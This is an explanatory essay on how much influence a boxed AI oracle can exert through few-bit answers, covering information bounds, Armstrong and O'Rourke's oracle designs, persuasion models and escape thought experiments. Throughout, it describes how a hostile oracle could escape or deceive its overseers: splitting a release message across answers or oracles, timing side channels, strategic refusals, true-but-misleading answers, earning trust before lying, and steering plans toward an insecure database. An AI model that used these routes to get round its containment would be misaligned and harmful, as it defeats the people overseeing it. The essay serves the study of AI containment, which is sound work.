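### What an answer is worth

People consult an oracle because they expect to make better decisions. Suppose a questioner must choose one of several actions, each with a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on facts he doesn't know. Without the oracle he would take the action with the highest average payoff. If he hears the answers first, his average payoff can rise by at most

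√(I/2),

where I is the mutual information between the answers and the facts, measured in nats. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The limit follows from a result in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) about researchers who run many analyses and report the most striking one. Luck helps to make a result striking, so the reported figure tends to be too high. Russo and Zou proved that on average it is too high by at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the results and the choice of which one to report, and σ measures how widely each result varies. For quantities between 0 and 1, σ can be set to 1/2, which gives √(I/2).

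The same bound applies to decisions, with actions in place of analyses and their payoffs in place of results. The questioner's payoff exceeds the usual average payoff of the actions he picks by at most √(I/2). Without the oracle, he would have taken the action with the highest usual average, so he can't gain more than √(I/2) from the answers.

The simplest test is to guess whether a hidden coin shows heads, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. Guessing blind earns 0.5 on average.

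| How often the oracle is wrong | Information in the answer | Limit on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.53 bits | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.19 bits | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 45 times in 100 | 0.007 bits | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The limit is nearly exact for unreliable answers. Because it grows with the square root of the information, even very little information can be useful. For example, less than a hundredth of a bit is enough to raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 55%.

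The formula is less useful for reliable answers. It gives a limit of 0.83 for two full bits and 1.02 for three. No payoff can rise by more than 1, so the formula gives no useful limit from three full bits on. Summing over the transcripts gives a tighter limit. By the same steps as before, n answers can multiply the best average payoff by at most 2^n, so the gain is at most 1 − 1/2^n, which is 0.875 for three answers.

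The square-root limit can also be far too loose for rare warnings. If the questioner expects a yes 99% of the time, the answer carries 0.08 bits and the formula gives a maximum gain of 0.17. The real gain can't exceed 0.01, because someone who always acted as if the answer were yes would do just as well in the 99% of cases where it is yes.

These bounds limit what people can gain by listening to an oracle, but not what they can lose by trusting one that misleads them. A machine that always says yes conveys no information, but someone who asks it whether to press a button, and believes the answer, will press it. Even without misplaced trust, an oracle with its own aims may be of little use. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a person guessing a string of bits while an AI tries to get as many guesses of 1 as possible. If the AI reveals information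 in the way that best serves this aim, the person scores at most one and a half times as much as without the AI.

### Empowerment

The limits above apply to one outcome or one decision at a time. Empowerment measures an agent's influence over everything that could happen next. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to later states of the world, roughly how many bits the agent could send by acting to someone who sees only the results. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give its upper limit as T · log2 |A| for an agent that chooses among |A| actions T times. An oracle that gives n yes/no answers therefore has at most n bits of empowerment.

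*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026, working draft) proves that if nothing is left to chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach. An oracle that gives one yes/no answer can choose between at most two outcomes, so it has at most one bit of empowerment. This limit is the same however much is at stake, even if the answer decides whether a country goes to war.

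High empowerment doesn't mean that an agent can get what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who ask how a robot should measure the power of the person it is helping, describe a robot that maximises the person's empowerment by giving them control of many things irrelevant to their goals. They also point out that if someone rewired the controls so that each goal led to the wrong result, an observer could still tell from the results which goal the person was pursuing, though the person would never achieve it. In their simulations of random environments, the measures of power picked the same best situation about as often as a coin flip would.

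In Csaky's numerical example, an agent that seeks only empowerment chooses to control an irrelevant variable with 256 settings and never learns the four bits it needs for its task. It therefore has to guess, and succeeds one time in sixteen.

Low empowerment limits what an agent can achieve, but only on average over many goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and the coin argument gives a simple version for oracles. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and no two can happen together. If coin tosses chose the answers, the probabilities of these outcomes would add up to at most 1. Four answers from an oracle can raise each probability at most sixteenfold, so an oracle whose goal was picked at random from the thousand would achieve it at most 1.6% of the time. It might still be able to bring about any one of sixteen particular outcomes with certainty. Limiting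 an oracle to a few answers is therefore a weak safeguard if people's questions put the outcome it wants within its reach.

A system can appear to have influence when it has none. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) computed empowerment in small artificial worlds and found that a system with only one possible action has none. When a fixed outside schedule drove the system but was wrongly modeled as the system's own choice, the calculated empowerment was one bit. Similarly, a truthful oracle that answers "Is it raining?" may affect whether people take umbrellas, but the weather determines its answer.

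An oracle's answers can also increase the listener's empowerment by much more than one bit per answer. Suppose a control panel has 1,000 switches and unlocks with a 20-bit code, with only one attempt allowed. Someone who doesn't know the code has practically no influence over the switches. After 20 yes/no answers he knows the code and can set the switches in any of 2^1000 ways, so he has gained about 1,000 bits of empowerment. The coin bound still holds, because random answers would have given him the right code with a probability of about one in a million.

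This example seems to conflict with a result in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compare a controller that observes a system with one that acts blindly, and conclude that each bit observed lets the controller lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than a blind controller could. Their simplest case is a bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. A blind controller can't make the bit less random, but one that has observed its value can set it to 0 every time, which removes one bit of entropy.

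With the control panel, however, 20 bits of knowledge let someone put 1,000 randomly set switches in order. The two results are compatible if the blind controller gets to act from the most favourable starting point, such as a panel whose code is already fixed and known, where it could set every switch. The limit of one extra bit of order per bit observed therefore applies only to someone who already has the means of control. When a person needs a secret to gain those means, a few bits can add much more order.

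Csaky also considers an agent that learns about the world and acts on it through the same narrow interface. If b bits account for the whole connection between the agent's actions and its observations, its influence and its learning add up to at most b. For an oracle, b must include the questions as well as the answers. A typed question of 100 characters may carry about 100 bits, so this theorem gives a much looser limit on the oracle's influence than counting its answers does.

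### Other channels and the size of q

The limit of 2^n · q assumes that the oracle affects the world only through its answers. If it can also vary how long it takes to reply, and people can tell eight different delays apart, each reply has sixteen possible forms instead of two. Twenty such replies can convey as much as 80 yes/no answers. This is why Christiano had his filter report after exactly ten minutes.

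The bound also depends on whether we count answers in total or per person. If a million people each ask an oracle ten questions, it gives ten million answers, and after that many doublings the bound exceeds 1 for any realistic q. But if one person acting alone could cause the disaster, we can apply the bound to each person's ten answers separately. The total risk is then at most a million times 1,024 · q, or about a billion times q. This doesn't work if several people would have to act together to cause the disaster.

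People can make q smaller by adding safeguards that don't depend on the oracle. Suppose they ask whether an unsafe reactor design is safe, and will build it only if the oracle says yes and three inspectors approve it. If each inspector independently misses the flaw one time in a hundred, a coin toss in place of the oracle's answer would get the reactor built one time in two million, and the oracle can at most double that chance. If hearing a yes made the inspectors less careful, q would be higher, because a yes from the coin would have the same effect on them.

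The difficulty is that people ask questions because they intend to use the answers. The more weight they give the answers, the more a coin answering in the oracle's place would affect the outcome. A laboratory that does whatever the oracle recommends has a high q for every outcome on its list of options, even if it strictly limits the number of questions.

In principle, people could estimate q by secretly replacing the oracle's answers with coin flips and counting the disasters. If none happens in N trials, they can be about 95% sure that q is below 3/N. For the risk from 20 answers to be below 1%, q would have to be below about one in 100 million, and showing that would take around 300 million trials without a disaster. In that many trials, the coin would produce each of the million possible transcripts about 300 times. Anyone who relies on a tiny q therefore has to justify it by how people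 make the decision and what safeguards surround it.

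## Game theory: an answerer with aims of its own

We can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which answers an oracle with aims of its own would give, and what a listener who knows it has such aims should believe.

### An oracle that wants to get out

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a deliberately bad case, in which the oracle answers each question with whatever output will bring it the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible output, e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle always outputs e. They don't try to guess what e might contain, because they want designs that stay safe however clever the oracle is.

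Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list L of answers, and people have made sure that none of them leads to its release. Since e, the message that would free it, isn't on the list, the oracle's best choice is the listed answer that earns the most reward. To allow answers on any subject, people can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit every message shorter than that. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would free it.

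The value of K depends on the question. If people ask the oracle "Should we let you out?" and intend to follow its answer, K is one bit. A message is dangerous because of what people do when they hear it, so they have to check the list again for each new question.

The people asking also choose how to reward the answer. For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

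R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the named company's rank at the end of the week. With 101 companies, naming the best one earns 1, the eleventh best 0.9 and the worst 0. The oracle gains nothing by naming a bad company unless it cares about something besides this reward.

### Why the reward must end with the question

If the oracle collected reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are each on the list but together spell out e. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, meaning it depends only on what happens before the episode ends, and people ask the next question after that.

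Using a new oracle for each question doesn't remove the problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but the two halves can form 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked whether those are safe. A set of answers L can be safe while L × L, the set of all pairs of answers from L, is not. If one of the pairs would free both oracles, each can work out which half to supply without communicating with the other.

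Christiano argued that his genies wouldn't conspire because one of them would have to die for the others. That argument fails here, since both oracles get the maximum reward if the plot succeeds and neither has to make a sacrifice.

The remedy is to check the first half before asking for the second. If the 10 bits are codes for two separate 5-bit locks, people can try the first code, reward or punish the first oracle, shut it down, and then consult the other. If a single lock needs all 10 bits, they can't judge either half alone. Requiring this check rules out asking for a plan one bit at a time, because nobody can tell whether the first bit is right without the rest. The low-bandwidth design is therefore safe partly because it forbids the long series of answers that could spell out any plan.

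In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing this work, a reader asked whether episodic reward assumes that the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, so they can define the reward to stop when the episode ends and train the oracle on it. This answers the objection for an oracle that wants exactly the reward people defined. But training might produce an oracle that wants something else, and then the proof doesn't apply.

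### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can make itself true. Suppose that if the oracle stays silent, company A's shares will rise 5%, B's 4% and C's 1%. If buyers react to the oracle's choice by adding half a point to the named share's rise, A's shares rise most whichever company it names. If they add three points, A's shares rise most if the oracle names A (8%), and B's rise most if it names B (7%). Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle can choose which of the two companies does best.

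Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the same answer would earn the oracle the most whether it speaks or stays silent. The question about shares meets this condition when buyers react weakly but not when they react strongly. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the problem without limiting the length of the answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing from influencing readers, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

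Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's errors fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the predictions people read would have had to predict 10.5 for this company, the only figure that would come true after people read it.

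A counterfactual oracle is useful only where the cases in which nobody sees its answer resemble the cases in which people do. For example, it can't predict whether a medical treatment will work unless people try the treatment whenever its answer is hidden.

### A prize for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to ask one of these oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, gives the example of a funder with a million AI safety projects to choose from. The funder asks the low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, picks another team at random, pays both for a year, and rewards the oracle if the funder judges that its team did better. The funder doesn't need to define good research in advance, as long as he can recognise it afterwards.

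Naming one project in a million takes 20 bits, but the reward is nearly the same for all of the top thousand. The best project would beat any rival, and the thousandth best would still beat 99.9% of them. An oracle that also cared slightly about something else could therefore name any of the top thousand and lose almost no reward, which gives it about 10 bits of free choice.

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* The prize for low-bandwidth questions went jointly to Wei_Dai, for predicting crimes, and William_S, for having the oracle criticise plans. Criticism is a good use because people can often judge an objection once someone has pointed it out. Predicting crimes is harder, because if the police act on a prediction and prevent the crime, the prediction turns out false. Wei_Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. In one of his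 entries, the oracle would predict the best posts on a research forum, so that researchers could read their own future work early.

Some of the most useful entries were objections. A contestant called cousin_it suggested asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the message that people a week in the future would most want to send back, then pointed out a flaw in his own idea. If people kept passing messages back this way, a hostile AI that arose decades later could write one that would be relayed to the present. Armstrong gave him $150 for finding this "bucket chain".

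He also saw a milder version of the problem for low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose a hostile AI is about to arise, and one of the listed courses of action would stop it. The oracle will recommend a different course if it expects the hostile AI to win and then give it the maximum reward. This can happen without a secret message, and even if every answer seemed safe when people drew up the list, as long as an outsider can take control of the oracle's reward before the episode ends.

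### What a persuader can do with one signal

Economists have mostly studied advisers who want a particular decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows 30% of defendants are guilty, so she acquits if she hears nothing more. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time.

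He can double that with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get this report. A judge who understands the investigation knows that a defendant reported guilty is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Convicting is then as good as acquitting, and the model assumes she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

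No investigation could raise this figure, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 in every hundred defendants are. The same reasoning limits any adviser. If a listener acts only when something is at least T likely, and its prior probability is p, the adviser can get her to act at most p/T of the time. The 2^n · q bound sets no limit here, because a coin flip would secure a conviction half the time and the bound allows one answer to double that. The judge's requirement that guilt be at least 50% likely limits convictions to 60%.

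The report doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, though. She reaches the right verdict for 70 people out of every hundred, 30 guilty and 40 innocent, and she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone. The report carries 0.28 bits of information, less than a third of the 0.88 bits an accurate report would carry.

All this assumes that the prosecutor chooses the investigation openly and commits in advance to reporting its result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where a law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. If the prosecutor could say whatever he liked after seeing the evidence, he would say "guilty" every time, the judge would ignore him, and nobody would be convicted.

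Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can commit in advance to a rule for what to report does at least as well as he would under any other rules of communication. So 60% is also the most an oracle can achieve without such a commitment, provided the judge reasons correctly and knows how the oracle decides what to report. The limit doesn't hold for a judge who believes whatever the oracle says, because he would convict every time it said "guilty".

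An economist who posted *bayesian persuasion* on LessWrong suggested using the model to study persuasive AI. One commenter doubted that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases, and the model requires the judge to reason from such a list.

### Rationing the persuader's messages

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader never needs more signals than the listener has actions, because he can replace each message with a recommendation of the action it would have led to. Two signals are enough for a choice between convicting and acquitting. An oracle that may answer only yes or no therefore has as much power over a rational judge's verdict as one that can write at any length. Restricting its output helps against flattery and threats, which work on real people but not on the judge in this model.

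The limit starts to matter when there are more than two actions. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, worked out how much a persuader can achieve with k messages. To apply one of their results, suppose a laboratory has eight drugs, exactly one of which works, each equally likely. It will develop a drug only if that drug has at least a 50% chance of working. The oracle wants the laboratory to develop a drug and doesn't care which.

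| Messages the oracle can send | How often the laboratory develops a drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 or more | always |

With one yes/no answer, the oracle can send two messages. It recommends drug 1 whenever that drug works and on one in seven of the other occasions. The recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for the laboratory to follow it, so the laboratory develops a drug a quarter of the time. With two yes/no answers, the oracle can send four messages and recommend any of the first four drugs. If one of them works, it names that one, and otherwise it names one of the four at random. The laboratory then develops a drug every time, as the oracle wants, and is wrong half the time.

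Aybas and Turkel proved that, if a persuader's worst possible payoff is counted as zero, going from k to k + 1 messages can raise its payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). In the table, going from three to four messages doubles the payoff, which is the most this limit allows, since 2/(3 − 1) = 1. A tenth message can raise the payoff by at most a quarter. Most of the protection from rationing messages therefore comes from keeping their number very small.

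Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, studied problems in which the n options look alike to the listener beforehand, such as products in a random order. They found that a persuader with k signals can always get at least k/n of the payoff it would get with n signals, and that in the worst cases it gets no more. With eight options, a persuader limited to yes or no could therefore lose up to three quarters of its payoff, the same share that the oracle in the table loses.

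An oracle that advises on many decisions can get around a limit on how much it can say by combining the decisions. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm seeking investors for a large number of projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the investors approve one only if they think it is at least 7/8 likely to be good. With one message per project, the firm can get 4/7 (about 57%) of the projects approved.

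If the firm has only one message for every two projects, it could use its messages on half of the projects, which would get 2/7 of all projects approved, or about 29%. It does better by sending one message about each pair, saying "approve both" whenever both projects are good and one time in six when only one is. When the investors hear this message, each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, so they approve both, and a third of all projects are approved overall. By combining more and more projects, the firm can get the approval rate close to 51.9%.

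So halving the number of answers reduces the firm's success by only about a tenth. The best unlimited scheme uses just 0.69 bits per project, so a limit of half a bit isn't much of a restriction. Allowing an oracle one yes/no answer for every two decisions therefore barely reduces its influence, though people may expect the limit to halve it.

The best scheme can be hard to compute. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that with a cap on the number of signals, even getting within a fixed factor of the persuader's best payoff is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. This gives the asker little protection, because the result describes the worst cases, and Gradwohl and colleagues give fast methods for many problems with similar options.

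### Answers without commitment

An ordinary oracle hasn't committed itself to anything, and the questioner hears only what it chooses to say. Economists call this "cheap talk", and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. In their model, an adviser can send any message without penalty, whatever he knows, and the listener takes his motives into account.

Suppose a patient needs between 0 and 100 mg of a drug, and every amount is equally likely. The doctor wants to give the dose the patient needs. The oracle knows that dose but wants her to give 10 mg more. She asks, "Does the patient need less than 50 mg?" If she believes the answer, she gives 25 mg after a yes and 75 mg after a no, the middle of each range. For a patient who needs 45 mg, the oracle wants her to give 55 mg. That is closer to 75 than to 25, so the oracle falsely answers no. It does the same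 for every need between 40 and 50 mg.

A doctor who expects this will take "no" to mean "above 40" and give 70 mg, or 20 mg after a yes. The oracle then has reason to answer no whenever the need is above 35. If they both keep adjusting, the dividing line settles at 30, and the doctor gives 15 mg after a yes and 65 mg after a no. At a need of 30, the oracle wants a dose of 40 mg, which is halfway between the two doses, so it has no reason to move the line further.

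Letting the oracle say more wouldn't help. For three different answers to be believable, each range of doses would have to be 40 mg wider than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit into 100 mg. So even if the oracle could write pages, the doctor could believe no more than one yes/no answer can convey. If the oracle wanted 25 mg too much, she couldn't believe even that one answer. If it wanted only 5 mg too much, three different answers would be believable. How much an oracle can usefully tell people may depend more on how far its aims differ from theirs than on how much it is allowed to say.

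When the patient needs 35 mg, the oracle's "no" is literally false, but it doesn't mislead the doctor, who understands it as "above 30". *Lying and deception in games*, an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, makes this distinction between lying and deceiving. It counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. By this definition, a true answer can deceive. Suppose a reactor is unsafe but nobody has noticed, and someone asks the oracle, "Has any inspector reported a fault?" The true answer, no, makes people more confident in the reactor, while a false yes would have left them closer to the truth about its safety. An oracle that is forbidden to say anything false can therefore still deceive people if it can influence which questions they ask.

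### Trust earned and spent

The proof sketch against the yes/no oracle assumes that an oracle can earn trust by answering correctly for a long time and then use that trust. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes situations in which the adviser then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

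How much a good record should count depends on what a hostile oracle would have done. Suppose a questioner thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that an oracle is friendly, and the oracle then answers 100 small questions correctly. If a hostile oracle would lie about one small question in ten, it would answer all 100 truthfully only about once in 38,000 tries, so the odds rise to about 340,000 to 1. If a hostile oracle would wait for an important question before lying, it would also have answered all 100 correctly, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

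At those odds, the questioner should follow the oracle's advice only if the harm from a lie would be less than nine times the benefit from the truth. A plan that might destroy humanity's future would fail that test even after a million correct answers. The sketch's premise therefore holds for people who take the oracle's record at face value or who trusted it too much to begin with, but not for people who expect the trick.

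How long a hostile oracle stays honest depends on how fast the stakes grow and how likely people are to keep asking. Suppose it gains whatever is at stake in the question it lies about, and nobody believes it afterwards. Suppose also that after each question there is a 90% chance that people will ask another. If the stakes double with every question, waiting for the next one multiplies the expected gain by 1.8, so the oracle stays honest. If they grow by only 5%, waiting multiplies it by 0.945, so the oracle lies immediately, while the stakes are still small.

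People who don't know an oracle's motives could therefore start with unimportant questions and raise the stakes slowly. This fails if an emergency forces them to ask something important early. It also fails if the oracle expects to be in use indefinitely, because then any growth in the stakes gives it a reason to wait before deceiving them.

The sketch also assumes that after a failed attempt the oracle can go back to behaving well and try again later. It can do that only if people don't recognise the failed attempt as a lie. An oracle that sometimes makes honest mistakes has an advantage here, since people may think one disastrous answer was a mistake too.

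### Truthful advice to rivals

An oracle with good aims can still do harm if the wrong people hear its answers. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which the number of bits matters. A defender picks top or bottom, an attacker picks left or right, and one of them wins. There are four equally likely states, and neither player knows which one holds. In states A and B only the defender's choice matters, and she wins by picking bottom in A or top in B. In states C and D only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins by picking left in C or right in D. Both players hear anything the oracle says.

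In Mattsson and colleagues' scheme, the oracle names the state if it is A or B and sends the same message for C and D. The defender then wins three quarters of the time. A single well-chosen yes/no answer can do equally well.

| What the oracle tells both players | How often the defender wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| Whether the state is A | 3/4 |
| Whether the state is C | 1/4 |
| The exact state | 1/2 |

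If the answer to "Is it A?" is yes, the defender picks bottom and wins. If the answer is no, she picks top, which wins in state B, and the attacker still can't tell C from D. "Is it C?" helps the attacker in the same way. So whoever chooses the question decides which player the answer helps.

The mere presence of a truthful oracle can hurt the person it is trying to help. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker, who doesn't know which, can make a major attack, a minor attack or none. Without an oracle, his best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2.

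Now an oracle joins the game. It knows whether she is strong, wants her to do well, and can prove what it says. If she is strong, it says so, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. But the attacker then knows that silence means she is weak, so he responds to it with a major attack and she loses 10. On average she loses 3.5, although the oracle never lies and always does what is best for her at the time.

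She would be better off if the oracle could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, its promise of silence isn't credible, because the oracle will want to speak whenever she is strong. Limiting the length of its answers wouldn't help her, because one bit is enough to reveal that she is strong, and the attacker will infer from silence that she is weak.

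## Thought experiments: how much one bit can do

By the 2^n · q bound, one yes/no answer can at most double the chance of an outcome, so a single bit is dangerous only when the outcome was already fairly likely. Writers on AI risk have imagined several such situations, which differ mainly in who thought of the options the oracle chooses between.

### One choice inside a long plan

In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Fischer considers an oracle that can write out whole plans and may have aims of its own. People can test whether a plan is good enough for their purpose, but they can't tell whether it hides sabotage. Fischer proposes leaving the oracle very few plans to choose from. To do this, people pick a random formula that turns any text into a number and accept a plan only if it passes their test and its number is 0.

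Suppose a trillion possible plans are good enough, a thousand of those hide sabotage, and the formula gives 0 for one text in ten million. About 100,000 good plans pass this filter. The chance that any sabotaged plan does is at most one in 10,000. People can tighten the filter until only a couple of plans remain, and an oracle choosing between two plans has one bit of choice, however long the plans are.

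The writer Gwern objected in a comment that dangerous plans aren't rare, because a plan can be dangerous without any sabotage. In his first example, people ask an oracle with no hostile aims for a way to cure cancer, and its plan stores the results in an online database. The plan never mentions changing the database's default password, which has nothing to do with cancer. Strangers find the database within hours, copy the oracle from the backups, and strip out its safety training. The people had requested the plan dozens of times and studied every version, but none contained anything suspicious.

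Gwern then gives the oracle a hostile aim and exactly one bit to pursue it with. The plan can use either of two respectable database programs, only one of which has a history of insecure default settings. The oracle will almost certainly escape if the plan uses that one, but not if it uses the other. The oracle picks the insecure program every time and gives true reasons, such as its flexibility. The reviewers see that every plan uses the same program, and they approve it.

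A planner that chose between the programs by tossing a coin would let the oracle out half the time. The hostile oracle raises this to nearly 100%.

Fischer replied that this is ordinary computer security, which should be much easier than defending against a superintelligence, since the threats are only people and accidents. The owners could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and run the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed that the method doesn't protect against careless owners, and said it was meant for people with the time and will to be careful.

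Another reply was that Gwern had miscounted the bits. The oracle in his story controls the bit that matters, not a random one. Suppose the plan involves 1,000 two-way choices and only the choice of database affects security. An oracle that can change any one of those choices is picking from 1,000 changes, which conveys about ten bits. But if Fischer's filter leaves two plans, the oracle can only choose between them, without changing either, and both may use the secure database.

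The reply is correct but less reassuring than it seems. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database and the filter lets through only one at random, that plan is insecure half the time, even though the oracle has no choice. If the filter lets through two, at least one is insecure 75% of the time. The figure rises to 94% with four plans and 99.6% with eight. Because the flaw is so common, a three-bit choice among eight plans gives the oracle almost everything that it has in Gwern's story.

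Fischer's method assumes that dangerous plans are a tiny fraction of the acceptable ones, and it works where that is true. A commenter worried about backdoors that need a particular piece of code, a compiler bug and a hardware fault together. Fischer replied that such combinations should be very rare among valid programs, so a random filter would remove them. The assumption fails for a forgotten password and for the side effects of a machine that does just what its owner asked, because neither is rare. As an example of such side effects, another commenter imagined giving James Watt a nuclear power station without telling him about radioactivity.

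### An oracle that says "undetermined"

Gwern's oracle can also refuse to answer. Suppose the filter lets through one plan at a time, and people who get no answer draw a new random formula and ask again. The oracle can stay silent until the surviving plan uses the insecure database. This takes two draws on average, and the oracle always succeeds, even though each draw leaves it only one plan. Fischer warned of a worse version, in which people respond to silence by loosening the filter until a sabotaged plan gets through.

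An oracle limited to yes, no and "undetermined" can use the third word in the same way. Suppose a funder asks whether each of ten research proposals will work, and four of them would. The oracle never gives a false yes or no, perhaps because people would catch it, but nobody can check whether a question is too hard for it. If the funder pays only for proposals that get a yes, the oracle can choose any of the sixteen combinations of the four to be funded. An oracle whose goal is to get a certain kind of laboratory built can say yes to the one proposal that needs it and "undetermined" to the other three. The funded research would succeed, and nobody would find a false answer in the oracle's record.

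A truthful oracle can steer research this way without anyone decoding a hidden message, though it can't add a proposal of its own. Its influence also depends on the funder treating "undetermined" as a mark against a proposal. If he judged those three proposals as he would have without an oracle, their only disadvantage would be that the fourth had a yes. With a fixed budget, that may still be enough to keep them from being funded.

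The number of patterns an oracle can choose from grows quickly with the number of questions. A commenter on Fischer's post counted one bit for each question that the oracle can answer or refuse, and wondered whether the oracle could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". A kilobyte takes about 8,000 questions. Even an oracle that refuses only 50 of 1,000 questions can choose which 50 in about 2^282 ways. Most of those patterns would achieve nothing, since a refusal matters only if it changes what people do next.

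People could mix in questions that they have already answered by other means. If one question in ten is a decoy that the oracle can't recognise, an oracle that refuses 50 questions has about a 0.5% chance of avoiding every decoy. Fischer made a similar point about using several oracles. To refuse without being caught, all of them would have to predict which questions people could settle without their help. Decoys protect well against refusals on familiar subjects, but people have none to offer on questions far beyond what anyone knows.

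### Which cure to test first

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed letting a confined AI answer only "safe questions", which a person could have answered without its help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that he thinks are equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy considered this question safe because either answer might be right, a person could have given the same answer by a lucky guess, and the answer fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A group of experts would vet each question.

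If exactly one of the candidates works and the scientist tests them one at a time, we can calculate how much a hostile answer would slow the scientist down. The table extends the example to longer lists. The AI names only the candidate to test first, and if that one fails, the scientist tests the rest in random order.

| Candidates | Average wait if he guesses | Wait after an honest answer | Average wait after a hostile answer |
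|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| 16 | 25.5 years | 3 years | 27 years |

A hostile answer makes the search a year and a half longer on average than guessing, however long the list is, because it wastes one test that guessing would have wasted half the time anyway. An honest answer saves more time as the list grows. With two candidates, the scientist should expect to gain only if he thinks the AI is more likely to be honest than not, but with sixteen, a chance of honesty above one in sixteen is enough. If the AI ranked all sixteen, however, a hostile one could put the real cure last and make him wait 48 years.

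The way the scientist framed the question gives him good terms for consulting a machine that nobody trusts, since he supplied the candidates himself and the test will expose a bad answer. But Yampolskiy's claim that such help could only speed up progress, without changing the outcome, is too strong. Suppose both cures work, but one makes patients infertile twenty years later. The scientist considers them equal because neither he nor the experts who vet the question know this. A hostile AI that knows the difference would pick the harmful cure every time, whereas guessing would pick it half the time.

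The vetting also covers only one question at a time. Twenty questions could each pass review as safe, but together their answers let the AI select a combination of choices that random guessing would produce about once in a million tries.

A critic doubted that anyone could find a question of this sort worth asking. That seems wrong, since laboratories often have to decide which of several promising candidates to test first. The critic also asked what would stop a determined superintelligence from getting people to relax the rules bit by bit. This is harder to answer, because the rules don't keep people from changing them. The same critic objected to Yampolskiy's plan to have only unintelligent programs handle the AI, arguing that a superintelligence could manipulate a program too. Yampolskiy thought that secure long-term confinement was unlikely, and hoped mainly to delay the harm.

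### Learning from a slow signal

All these cases concern what an oracle can do with a few bits of output, whereas Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about what a clever reasoner can do with a small input. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star every 1,005 milliseconds. They stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 changes. The whole message is half a megabyte, and much of it is repetitive.

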